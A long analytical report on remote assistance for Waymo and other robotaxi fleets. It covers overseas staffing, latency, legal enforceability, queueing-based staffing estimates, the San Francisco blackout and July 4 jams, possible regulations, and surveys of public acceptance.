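Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only company where a substantial share of assistants had no American driving licence. The office argued that a foreign licence is no substitute, because a licence shows that someone has passed an exam on the rules of the road, and those rules differ between countries.

Waymo's Philippine assistants must hold a Philippine licence, have a clean driving record and speak English at upper-intermediate level or better. Waymo says it also trains them on the road rules where its cars drive, tests them on each type of request before they handle it, and makes every assistant recertify every six months.

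Markey is right that a Philippine licence is little evidence that its holder knows when a driver in Texas must stop for a school bus. But a Michigan licence doesn't test knowledge of Texas law either, and Waymo's American assistants help cars in several states. A licence is also an imprecise test of whether someone can do the job. Motional makes an exception for a few assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, which doesn't affect their ability to recognise a stop sign on a screen.

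Testing assistants on the traffic law of each state they serve, wherever they live, would address Markey's objection more directly. Waymo's training may already amount to such a test, but the company writes and marks it itself. In 2025 Waymo had the certification body TÜV SÜD audit the programme, including a visit of several days to one of Waymo's centres, but the auditors used a standard written by an industry consortium.

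### How much difference distance makes

The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo told Markey that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network, and pointed out that its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures undermined this claim.

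Both are partly right. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so 1,000 miles adds only about 8 milliseconds, which is hard to detect among other delays. San Francisco is about 11,200 kilometres from Manila, so a signal over fibre needs at least about 56 milliseconds to travel between them. Distance alone therefore explains more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

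The extra delay hardly matters for remote assistance, because it adds only about 0.2 seconds per round trip to an exchange that already takes several seconds. However, Waymo's figures are medians, so half of all messages take longer. The company gave no worst case, although Markey had asked for one, and a rare delay of several seconds would matter more than the usual delay.

For remote driving, however, Germany's rules allow a total of 0.2 seconds for the picture and the command before the vehicle has to slow down. At Waymo's overseas latency, the two would take 0.5 seconds, and a car travelling at 50 km/h would immediately have to slow to 20 km/h. Waymo's American latency would also be too long, at 0.3 seconds in total, so keeping the driver in the country doesn't guarantee a fast enough link.

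The time difference may also be an advantage, though the hearing did not explore it. When it is the middle of the night in California, it is afternoon in Manila, so staff there can cover American nights during their own day. Aurora, whose assistants are all in the United States, puts them on 12-hour day or night shifts. Waymo's typical shifts last nine hours, but one runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., so some of its staff work overnight too.

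### Security and foreign law

The risk of the physical takeover that Markey fears depends on what an intruder could do from a remote assistant's desk. If Waymo describes its system correctly, an intruder could not steer a car. They could send wrong answers, but only to cars that had requested help, and only with the tools available to the agent's account. Waymo says it can move work to another centre if one goes down. These safeguards limit the possible damage but do not eliminate it, since a wrong answer was enough to send a car past a school bus in Austin.

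Markey's office also worried that foreign law, rather than American data protection rules, might govern an overseas centre. Waymo encrypts the connection, bans personal devices from the operations floor and controls who enters. These measures make theft harder but would not help much if a foreign court ordered a local vendor to hand over what its staff had seen.

### The agent in Michigan

In the only publicly documented case of a Waymo passing a school bus because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, the assistant was in Michigan, so a ban on foreign staff would not have prevented the mistake.

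The case cannot show that staff in the Philippines are as reliable as the American team. That would require error rates for each centre on the same type of question, such as whether a traffic light is working, in similar conditions. Overall error rates could mislead because the American team handles the hardest emergencies, so it might make more mistakes per request even if it is better at the job. Waymo already measures how often each agent is correct and how long each answer takes, so it probably has most of the data a regulator would need.

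### The wage argument

In 2020, Goodall made the economic argument for hiring remote operators in other countries by looking at call centres, where companies had already found they could hire people for less abroad. Pay has changed since then, but the saving from any given pay difference is easy to calculate.

If 35 of Waymo's 70 assistants on duty are in the Philippines around the clock, and each costs $10 an hour less than an American, the company saves about $3.1 million a year. That is about 15 cents a ride at the 400,000 paid rides a week Waymo reported in February. Filling those 35 positions around the clock would take about 150 full-time workers, which fits Waymo's reply that the number of jobs abroad is small compared with the mechanics, electricians and depot staff it needs in each city.

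The incentive to hire abroad is far stronger for remote driving because each driver controls one vehicle at a time, so the same $10 difference would save $10 for every hour a vehicle is moving. Remote driving is also the kind of work in which delay does the most harm.

### Why the Law Commission wanted a ban

Some British developers told the Law Commission that they might put remote driving centres in Estonia or Belarus, partly because costs could be lower. The Commission thought that distance might make drivers feel more detached from the road, but its reasoning was mostly about catching and punishing people who drove badly.

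English courts could probably try a remote driver who is based in another country. Under a 2004 appeal ruling, they can hear a case if a substantial part of the offence took place in England and Wales. The Commission believed that driving a vehicle on English roads would qualify, but no court has tested this.

Bringing a remote driver abroad to trial would be the hard part. Suppose a car in Leeds weaves across the road as if its driver were drunk, and the driver is in Minsk. British police would have to find out who was driving and persuade police in Minsk to give a breath test before the driver sobered up. They would also need foreign help to search the control centre. Even with enough evidence, Britain would still have to get the driver extradited, which is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. The Commission recalled the public anger after the United States did not extradite the driver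 in the crash that killed the motorcyclist Harry Dunn in 2019.

Regulating the company would be no easier. British inspectors could not walk into a foreign centre to check its staffing and rest breaks, and a company with no assets in Britain could ignore a fine.

Most respondents to the Commission's question thought remote driving from abroad was not feasible without international agreements. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety said it "could be catastrophic from a safety point of view", and mentioned drivers' qualifications, connections and liability. Two companies were more hopeful. The delivery-robot company Starship suggested that the operator could keep some physical presence in Britain. Trilvee proposed a licensed operator, extra training on British signs and driving on the left, and a location from which Britain could extradite people.

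The Law Commission advised ministers to refuse permits for remote driving from abroad in the short term and to make the practice a crime later. It would have allowed exceptions for countries whose agreements with Britain made the licensing rules enforceable.

The police would also have been able to stop and seize a vehicle that they reasonably believed someone was driving from abroad, as they can with an uninsured car. This is the most practical part of the proposal because the vehicle itself is in Britain, but officers would need some way to tell where the driver is.

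### Who has adopted such a rule

In Goodall's 2020 survey, only Florida required remote operators to work in the United States. The rule would probably not have covered Waymo's assistants, who answer a request and then return to a pool instead of monitoring a car.

California has adopted a narrower rule. Governor Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). From 1 July 2028, remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California, according to CalMatters' summary, *SB 1246* (2026).

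The original bill also covered assistants and required a Californian licence. Supporters argued that the bill would reduce delay and ensure that staff knew the state's traffic laws, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). But only residents can get a Californian licence, as the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) pointed out, so the bill would have excluded Americans in every other state. Although it was partly aimed at the Philippines, it would also have disqualified nearly all of Waymo's American assistants, who work in Arizona and Michigan.

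| Government | Where staff must be | Whom the rule covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | Remote drivers | In force since December 2025 |
| Florida | United States | People who engage or monitor a vehicle remotely | In force at the time of Goodall's 2020 survey |
| California | United States | Remote drivers | Signed in September 2026, applies from July 2028 |
| California, earlier version of the same bill | United States | Remote drivers, assistants and technicians sent to incidents | Dropped for assistants before the bill passed |
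| Britain | Great Britain | Remote drivers | Recommended by the Law Commission in 2023, not adopted |
| United States Congress | Not yet specified | Remote assistance staff | Markey promised a bill in March 2026 |

California's rule may not last until 2028. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee reported that a federal bill introduced that February would override all state and local laws on automated vehicles, but the committee was unsure whether Congress would pass it.

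### Should a ban cover assistants?

The Assembly Committee on Transportation reasoned that assistants perform no part of the dynamic driving task and so should not need an American licence. That follows from the definition of the job, but their answers might still hurt someone. The distinction between advising and driving also gives companies a reason to design their systems so that foreign staff advise the car instead of driving it. This is probably good if the car really checks the advice, but otherwise it lets people without an American licence in effect drive the car.

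The Law Commission's reasons for a ban on remote driving from abroad apply only partly to assistants. Its main worry was that a driver abroad could escape prosecution. An assistant can commit far fewer offences, so there is less need for extradition. If a licensed company in the country where the cars run must answer for what its assistants do, the authorities can fine it or stop its cars without pursuing anyone abroad. The reasons for a ban would apply in full to someone who must watch a moving car and stop it in an emergency, because the Law Commission counts that person as a driver.

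Inspection and evidence remain problems, especially for victims who have to prove fault, as they do in Texas, because the records and witnesses would be on another continent. If a Philippine vendor employed the assistant, the vendor would be vicariously liable for the assistant's mistake but might have no assets in Texas to seize.

A state could solve most of these problems without a ban. It could make the robotaxi company liable for a vendor's staff as it is for its own employees, require it to keep a copy of every exchange in the United States, and suspend its permit if a foreign centre refused to admit inspectors. Surprise visits and prompt alcohol tests would still be difficult. Waymo says it randomly tests 45 per cent of its assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months, but American officials would have to rely on the company to report the results from abroad accurately.

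Regulators could also divide the work by difficulty, as Waymo already does, and require companies to have the riskiest requests handled by operators in the country where the vehicles drive. They would have to decide which requests are risky enough. In its letter, Waymo lists checking whether a car is clean as a simple task and reserves crashes for its American team, but it does not say who may answer a question about a school bus.

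## How many vehicles one person may supervise

Hiring abroad lowers the hourly cost of a remote operator, but a company can save far more by having each operator serve more vehicles. Goodall put the cost of a dedicated call-centre worker in North America at $22 to $28 an hour. At $25, an operator adds $25 to the cost of each hour a vehicle is on the road if they serve only that vehicle, about $8.30 if they serve three, and 58 cents if they serve 43, which is roughly the ratio Waymo reported in February 2026. Goodall put the median American taxi or ride-hailing driver's earnings at $12.49 an hour, so a company that needed an American operator for every car would save nothing by removing the driver.

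The operator-to-vehicle ratio also determines how many operators have jobs and how likely a vehicle is to wait for help. Regulators have most reason to worry about the waiting, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may hold up an ambulance.

How many vehicles one person can supervise depends on the task. A remote driver can drive only one vehicle at a time. Someone who must spot danger on live video cannot safely watch many more, because two vehicles can get into trouble at the same time. An assistant who acts only on request can serve dozens, because few vehicles need help at once. National rules range from one vehicle per remote driver in Germany to three per safety officer in China, while several countries set no limit.

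### Treating a control centre as a call centre

To estimate how many assistants a fleet needs, Goodall used a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges. Call centres still use it to plan their staffing. It needs these quantities:

- *r*, the average number of requests one vehicle sends per hour;
- *n*, the number of vehicles on the road;
- *λ* = *r* × *n*, the requests the whole fleet sends per hour;
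- *μ*, the number of requests one operator can deal with per hour, which is 60 if each takes a minute;
- *a* = *λ* ÷ *μ*, the load;
- *m*, the number of operators on duty.

The load is the average number of operators who are busy at once. If it reaches *m*, requests arrive as fast as the staff can answer them, or faster, and the queue keeps growing. Below that level, the Erlang C formula gives *P*, the chance that a new request has to wait:

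*P = B ÷ (F + B)*

*F = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m−1)!*

*B = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m−a)*

The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. *F* is the total relative likelihood of all situations in which at least one operator is free, and *B* is the total for those in which all operators are busy. With two operators and a load of 1, for example, *F* is 2 and *B* is 1, so a third of requests wait even though each operator is idle half the time.

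The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that one vehicle's request does not make another's more likely, and that any free operator can take any request.

### An estimate for the whole United States

In 2020 Goodall applied this to an imagined United States in which every vehicle drives itself. Goodall estimated from travel surveys that 25.3 million vehicles would be on the road in the busiest hour of a Friday day shift, and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. Each vehicle would request help once every 397 hours. Operators would work 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off, as many emergency services do, so the total workforce would be twice the number needed to cover one day.

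Goodall also had to decide how often a vehicle requesting help could be left waiting for a free operator. Call centres typically aim to answer 80 per cent of calls within 20 seconds, which seemed too lax for a vehicle that might be in danger. Goodall instead required that such waits be no more frequent than sudden illness in human drivers. Airline pilots' medical records gave a rate of about 2.3 sudden illnesses per 10 million hours. If a vehicle requests help once every 397 hours, this limit allows only about one request in 11,000 to wait.

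On these assumptions, the country would need 4,074 operators if each request took one minute, 19,072 if it took five, and 37,538 if it took ten. Even the highest figure is less than 1 per cent of the 4.4 million Americans then employed as drivers, and the operators would also help private cars. Between 72 and 356 full-time operators could replace Uber's 3.9 million drivers worldwide, many of whom work part-time.

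The strict target for waiting has little effect on the number of operators needed. When Goodall tightened the permitted failure rate from one in a hundred hours to one in a billion, the number rose by only 6.3 per cent, because random requests from millions of vehicles largely even out. The request rate has a much larger effect. If each vehicle sent one five-minute request an hour, the country would need 7.2 million operators, well above the number of professional drivers.

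### Why disengagements are a poor substitute for requests

The figure of 397 hours comes from Waymo's 2018 test reports to California. The company's cars drove an average of 17,847 kilometres between disengagements (switch-offs of the automated system), and Goodall divided that distance by an average speed of 45 km/h.

Goodall used this rate because no better one was available, and acknowledged its problems. Test drivers initiated some of the disengagements themselves, and a driverless car might send more requests because it would face situations that the test cars had not encountered. The speed may also be wrong, because traffic on San Francisco's main roads averaged only 22 km/h. If failures depend more on time than on distance, the true hourly rate would be lower.

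A more basic problem is that many requests for help do not end automated driving. For example, a remote assistant may spend time answering a car's query about whether a traffic light is working, without the car ever disengaging.

Hubbard's figure for Waymo in California is one remote assistance stop about every 200 miles (320 kilometres), or every seven hours at 45 km/h. Such stops are some 55 times as frequent as the 2018 disengagements. At this rate, Goodall's method would give a national workforce of roughly 200,000 remote operators if each stop took one minute and 2 million if each took ten. These national figures are probably too high, because robotaxis drive mostly in cities, where delivery lorries and road works are common. But the prediction that remote operators would number less than 1 per cent of today's drivers now depends on software that needs help far less often.

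### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

The example below uses Waymo's reported staffing of about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis. The request rates are assumptions because Waymo would not disclose its own. Every row has 70 agents, and each request takes one minute.

| Vehicles | Assumed requests per vehicle per hour | Load (*a*) | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
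| 3,000 | 1 | 50 | About 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 3,000 | 1.2 | 60 | About 15% | 6 seconds |
| 4,000 | 1 | 66.7 | About 59% | 18 seconds |
| 3,000 | 1.4 | 70 | All, eventually | Grows without limit |

Delays stay short until nearly all the staff are busy, then grow very quickly. A 20 per cent rise in requests makes 30 times as many wait, though only for a few seconds. At 1.4 requests an hour the staff have no spare capacity, and every random burst adds to a backlog they never clear. In practice the backlog would eventually stop growing, because a car already waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests.

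The third row shows why a company must keep hiring as its fleet grows. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) shows how much larger Waymo's fleet was by June than the February figure. Waymo has presumably added agents since.

The assumed rates are probably too high for an ordinary day. Seventy agents have about 100,000 minutes of working time every 24 hours, and handling the 1,760 daily stops that Hubbard counted in California would take only a small part of that, even at several minutes each. Many requests may not count as stops, and the agents also serve other states. Still, these figures show no sign that Waymo was short of staff in normal conditions.

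At the same number of cars per agent, a small company's requests are more likely to wait than a large company's. A firm with 300 cars and 7 agents has the same number of cars per agent as Waymo. If each car made one request per hour and each request took one minute, about 32 per cent of the firm's requests would wait, compared with 0.5 per cent of Waymo's, because seven simultaneous requests are enough to occupy all the firm's agents.

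### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

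The cars had operated with little trouble for several hours that afternoon. Requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled for two minutes or longer, according to evidence from a March 2026 city hearing reported in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is about half the company's national fleet at the time, so the count may include some cars more than once. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to the local transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). Staff had to retrieve more than 60 cars in person, and police officers or firefighters moved two of those.

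People phoning Waymo also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The two delays made each other worse, because fire crews call the hotline when a car that is waiting for an answer blocks their way.

Erlang C assumes that requests are independent, which they were not in the power cut. One cause led hundreds of cars to send the same request, and a car that received an answer soon reached another dark signal. If 1,500 cars had sent requests at the same moment, 70 agents taking a minute per request would have needed about 21 minutes to answer them all, even with no requests from other cities.

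Goodall tested the model on a sudden emergency, a terrorist attack that put an extra million vehicles on the road in the busiest hour. At night, 57 per cent of requests would have had to wait. The delay would have averaged 8 seconds across all requests, or about 14 seconds for those in the queue. These short delays depend on Goodall's assumption that each vehicle would go on requesting help at its usual rate. In San Francisco, the problem was that each car needed help more often, not the number of cars.

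Before Waymo published its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor whose work on driverless cars Goodall drew on, listed other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. They included a loss of mobile service, cars that rejected every suggestion, and a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone would. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who helps a car at the back of such a line cannot get it moving until someone frees the car at the front.

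Given Waymo's account, the backlog is the best-supported explanation, though poor sorting may also have contributed. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded from the event that governments need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

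Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions with fewer requests to remote agents. In the model, this reduces *r* instead of raising *m*. It is cheaper than keeping hundreds of extra agents on duty, and it works immediately in the next power cut. However, it removes a check that Waymo had added as a precaution, so it is safe only if the cars can handle those junctions without help.

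The company told the hearing that it could also add assistants to match demand, and that having some of them in the Philippines had made no difference. It would not say how many extra staff it had hired or how many vehicles each operator handled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January the company had withheld even the number of stalled cars. Without those numbers, the city could not tell whether the new arrangements would be adequate. One city supervisor told KQED that Waymo's support was good enough for daily use but not for a disaster, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

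### The jams of 4 July 2026

Holidays, unlike power cuts, are predictable, and Goodall had listed them among the events for which a company could schedule extra operators. Waymo prepared for the 2026 Fourth of July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and had a team that could take manual control of stuck cars, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Cars still began to stall more than two hours before the display.

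Dozens of vehicles were stranded in and around the Presidio, the park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 were stuck in the only parking area for the show and that the gridlock trapped the city's shuttle buses.

The role of remote staff is much harder to establish here than in the power cut. Koopman suggested that there were too few of them. He told ABC7 San Francisco (*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026) that Waymo has only a few dozen assistants, so they cannot free 100 cars at once if those cars get stuck together. His inference is reasonable given the staffing figures, but Waymo has not confirmed a backlog of requests that night.

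There were also other causes. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and if the cars lost it too, no number of agents could have reached them. Waymo confirmed that some cars ran out of battery and needed a tow. Traffic blocked the tow trucks. The bridge was closed, and Gazetteer SF quotes Waymo as also blaming unplanned road closures.

Human drivers were moving slowly too. At 9 p.m. on July 4th, 66 per cent of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were travelling at 10 mph or less, according to company figures reported in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026). Uber blamed the congestion on stalled Waymos blocking a few important roads, but it competes with Waymo. Rafael Mandelman, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, thought the robotaxis were only one of many things that went wrong.

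More assistants would therefore probably have helped with some of the cars on 4 July, but not with those that had no signal or no charge. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concluded later that month that companies must either improve their technology for fast-changing situations or employ more remote emergency staff. For a night like this, they may need both, as well as a plan to keep cars out of the area.

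### What one person can keep up with

The calculations so far treat every operator as equally fast at any hour of the day. In practice, assistants begin each request looking at a street they have not been watching. They have to work out where the car is, what it is trying to do, who is moving nearby and why the software has stopped. A driver in the car would already know this from watching the road for the previous few minutes.

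The load also depends on how long agents take to handle each request. In the example of 3,000 cars each sending one request an hour, an increase in the average handling time from 60 seconds to 84 raises the load from 50 to 70, the same effect as a 40 per cent rise in requests. Emergencies are likely to increase both the number of requests and the handling time, since a junction full of stationary cars and police officers takes longer to understand than an empty one. Agents who try to clear the queue by answering faster are more likely to make the kind of mistake that sent a car past the school bus in Austin.

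Fatigue adds to the number of people needed. A reviewer of Goodall's paper pointed out that 12-hour shifts might be too long for a job that combines quiet periods, constant vigilance and actions that affect safety. Goodall agreed that this needed more research and suggested learning from studies of air traffic controllers. If every operator took a 15-minute break each hour, three desks would need four people, and the lowest national estimate would rise from about 4,070 to 5,430.

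By Goodall's estimates, operators would also have little time to recover between requests, because they would spend roughly 90 to 95 per cent of the busiest hour of each shift handling them. A large call centre can run this way without long queues, but it is doubtful that people can make good safety decisions for hours with only a few seconds between them.

People who monitor vehicles continuously have too little to do. Wartime research on radar operators showed that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Giving a supervisor more cars to watch keeps them busier but divides their attention, so it does not make any one car safer. Shorter turns at the screen help, and a car that does not rely on a person to notice danger avoids the problem.

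### A ratio, a deadline or a drill

A fixed ratio is the simplest rule to enforce, but it doesn't adjust for how often the cars need help. At China's ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty for 3,000 cars instead of 70. They could have answered 1,500 simultaneous questions about dark traffic signals in about two minutes. But most would have had nothing to do on an ordinary day, and at $25 an hour the extra staff would have cost the company about $200 million a year. Large fleets also need fewer people per car, so a ratio that works for a large fleet may leave a small one with long queues.

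A maximum response time directly limits the wait, which is what harms other people. The company can meet it by hiring more staff, improving its software or running fewer cars. California already requires companies to answer a first responder's call within 30 seconds, and a regulator could set a similar limit for requests from the cars.

Such a limit has to apply to the worst hour, not the average. If each car sent one request an hour, 3,000 cars running day and night would send about 26 million requests a year. If 20,000 of those requests waited far too long on a single evening, the company could still report answering more than 99.9 per cent on time. The regulator would also have to check that the answers were right.

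Of these rules, only the requirement for a tested surge plan is designed for many cars needing help at once. The company would have to show how many extra people it could bring in and how quickly, which cars they would answer first, and when it would stop taking passengers and park its fleet. The timing of that shutdown may matter most, because Waymo suspended its service in December after the backlog had formed, when many cars were already stuck. A plan that required it to suspend service as soon as waiting times began to rise would have left fewer cars in the road.

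San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for something similar after the July jams. In a letter that KQED describes, he wrote that companies should prove they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deploy their cars. Mandelman went further, wanting the state to consider banning Waymo's cars from the streets during major events. A ban would prevent such jams, but it would leave people without a ride when they most need one, and it could not be arranged in advance for a power cut.

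A surge plan covers only the events its planners anticipated. A company that had rehearsed the December power cut perfectly could still have failed in July, when it faced dead batteries and crowds instead of dark traffic signals. Regulators can reduce this risk by choosing the scenario themselves and including a loss of mobile service. There are also wider proposals for audits and simulations.

For remote assistants who respond to vehicles' requests, a response deadline measured in the worst hour and a tested plan for surges in requests would work better than a fixed ratio of vehicles to people, and cost less. A ratio makes more sense for people who must watch moving vehicles and step in without being asked. Those vehicles do not send requests that a regulator could time, so the number of vehicles each person watches is one of the few things an inspector can check.

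## Public willingness to accept vehicles with nobody on board

The traffic jams in San Francisco held up many people who had never ordered a robotaxi. A company can please its passengers and still lose its permission to operate if enough people outside its cars object. Public acceptance therefore has three parts:

- riding, or whether someone would travel in a vehicle with no driver on board;
- sharing the road, or whether they feel at ease walking, cycling or driving near one;
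- civic support, or whether they want such vehicles in their town, and on what terms.

People can choose whether to ride in a driverless car, but everyone who uses the streets has to share them with the vehicles. Public support for allowing them may depend on things other than how they drive, such as their effect on jobs. A person can also be willing to ride in one without supporting their use on public streets, or the reverse. UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes a study of 4,631 American adults in which people with more education and income tended to be more willing to ride in a driverless car, but were also more likely to believe that the technology could disrupt jobs and worsen inequality.

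### What people tell pollsters

In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report a survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026 that covers all three parts. Respondents rated their comfort on a five-point scale, and the figures below combine "somewhat" and "very" comfortable.

In 2025 the motoring organisation AAA asked people whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it. Puma reports the main result in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, and the car-buying site Kelley Blue Book gives the sample size as 888 adults. *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023), from the consumer research company JD Power, provides an earlier comparison for attitudes to sharing the road.

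| Kind of acceptance | Source and date of survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding | Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Comfortable riding alone | 24.7% |
| Riding | Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Comfortable sharing a ride with strangers | 16.1% |
| Riding | AAA, 2025, in Puma | Would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle | 13% |
| Riding | AAA, 2025, in Kelley Blue Book | Would not choose to ride in a robotaxi | 53% |
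| Riding | Pew Research Center, 2021, in UC San Diego | Probably or definitely would not want to ride | 62% |
| Sharing the road | Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Comfortable walking or cycling nearby | 22.0% |
| Sharing the road | Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Comfortable driving alongside | 24.5% |
| Sharing the road | JD Power, 2023 | Comfortable sharing the road with robotaxis (non-riders only) | 27% |
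| Civic support | JD Power, 2023 | Comfortable with testing on nearby streets and highways | 20% |
| Civic support | Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Communities should have a say in how transport uses AI | About 75% |

The wording explains some of the differences. Someone who is not "comfortable" may be neutral rather than opposed, since the scale has a midpoint. In AAA's survey, 13 per cent would trust the vehicle and about 60 per cent were afraid, so more than a quarter were neither.

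People can want community oversight of self-driving cars without wanting to ban them. Those who had ridden in one were as likely to want oversight as those who had not. Three in four also wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. A remote assistant does not give passengers that control, and a vehicle like Zoox's has no steering wheel.

These large surveys are all American. Researchers in other countries more often study what makes people accept the vehicles than how many do. The US Department of Transportation's *Prioritize Reliability and Safety in Design to Foster Situation Trust* (2026) summarises a German survey on automated taxis, which found that people's readiness to take the risk depended most on whether they trusted the technology in the particular situation. In Norway, *Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles* (2025) found more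 acceptance among people who were agreeable and open to new experiences, and less among those prone to anxiety. Neither result shows whether Germans or Norwegians are more willing to ride than Americans.

### Ridership has grown faster than confidence

American opinion has changed little as robotaxis have spread. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), produced with a research group at MIT, found growing awareness but no growth in confidence. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* reports that the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43 to 58 per cent in two years, while the confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100.

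AAA's trust figure fell from 15 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2024, then rose to 13 per cent in 2025. That rise is smaller than the survey's 4.4-point margin of error, so it may not be a real change. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers had become less comfortable with the idea of fully automated robotaxis but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. It covered only licensed drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation.

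Waymo's driverless rides in California alone reached about 1.5 million in September 2026. A taxi company does not need most people to like its product. If a quarter of American adults are comfortable riding alone, that is more than 60 million potential customers, far more than the current fleets could carry. Civic support depends on more people, because a council or state legislature answers to everyone who votes, including the three quarters who do not say they would be comfortable in the car.

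Batur and Pendyala estimate that 7 per cent of American adults have ridden in a self-driving car. That would be nearly 19 million people, which is probably too many for robotaxis alone. Waymo reported 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026, which would add up to about 21 million rides in a full year, many of them by regular customers. Some respondents may have been thinking of a shuttle, or of a friend's car with driver assistance.

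### Does riding create trust?

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, nearly 72 per cent of people who had ridden in an automated vehicle said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 per cent of other respondents. Companies can take this as a sign that scepticism will fade as more people try the service.

But the same gap would appear if rides changed nobody's mind and confident people rode first. There are more than enough confident people for this to be possible. By the survey's figures, about 20 per cent of American adults are comfortable riding alone but have never ridden, nearly three times the share who have ridden.

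Experience does seem to have some effect. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) reported confidence of 76 per cent among people who had ridden in a robotaxi and 20 per cent among those who had not. Two years later, the riders' figure was about the same. If only enthusiasts were confident, it should have fallen as the service reached more ordinary customers. However, the two surveys asked different questions, and riders are still an unusual group. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1 per cent of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1 per cent of those with some college education or an associate degree.

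For *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 811 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, of whom 376 had ridden in robotaxis and 435 had encountered them only as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. Among passengers, 82 per cent trusted the vehicles to be safe, compared with 43 to 45 per cent of the others. Even the lower figure was more than three times the national rate of 13 per cent that the researchers used for comparison.

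This is better evidence that familiarity helps, because the non-passengers had not sought out the cars. But the researchers acknowledge that the kind of people who live in the Bay Area may explain the difference. Their overall figure of 61 per cent may also be too high for residents as a whole, because nearly half the sample had ridden in the cars. If only a fifth of residents had, the same answers would give an average of about 52 per cent.

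The study also suggests that riding in an automated vehicle eases some worries more than others. Of the passengers, 45 per cent were concerned about a malfunction, compared with 63 per cent of pedestrians and cyclists, but about 55 per cent of every group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. This may be because a smooth ride reassures passengers about the software but doesn't change how other road users behave.

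Experience can also reduce trust. Carriero, Crabtree and colleagues (2020) surveyed and filmed riders on a low-speed automated shuttle. According to *Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles*, a summary of the study, riders who went through an emergency stop had worse experiences and were more likely to think the operator needed to intervene. People who rode more often reported better experiences and more confidence, but riders who disliked the shuttle presumably did not come back, so the frequent riders were partly self-selected too.

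To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to offer free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group of sceptics and survey the whole group before and after.

### Experiments with a human in reserve

Few experiments have tested whether passengers feel safer knowing that a person can step in from a distance, and the most direct one concerns aircraft. Chancey and Politowicz (2020), at NASA, gave 200 people written descriptions of an air taxi service. The descriptions varied at random among five arrangements, from a pilot on board to a distant system manager. People who read about a pilot flying by remote control were less willing to use the service than those who read about a pilot on board, because they trusted the automation less.

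This suggests that a remote pilot reassures people less than one on board. It does not show that a remote pilot is worse than no pilot, a comparison closer to the choice a robotaxi company faces. Passengers may also care more about having a pilot on board an aircraft than a driver in a car, because an aircraft cannot pull over and let them out.

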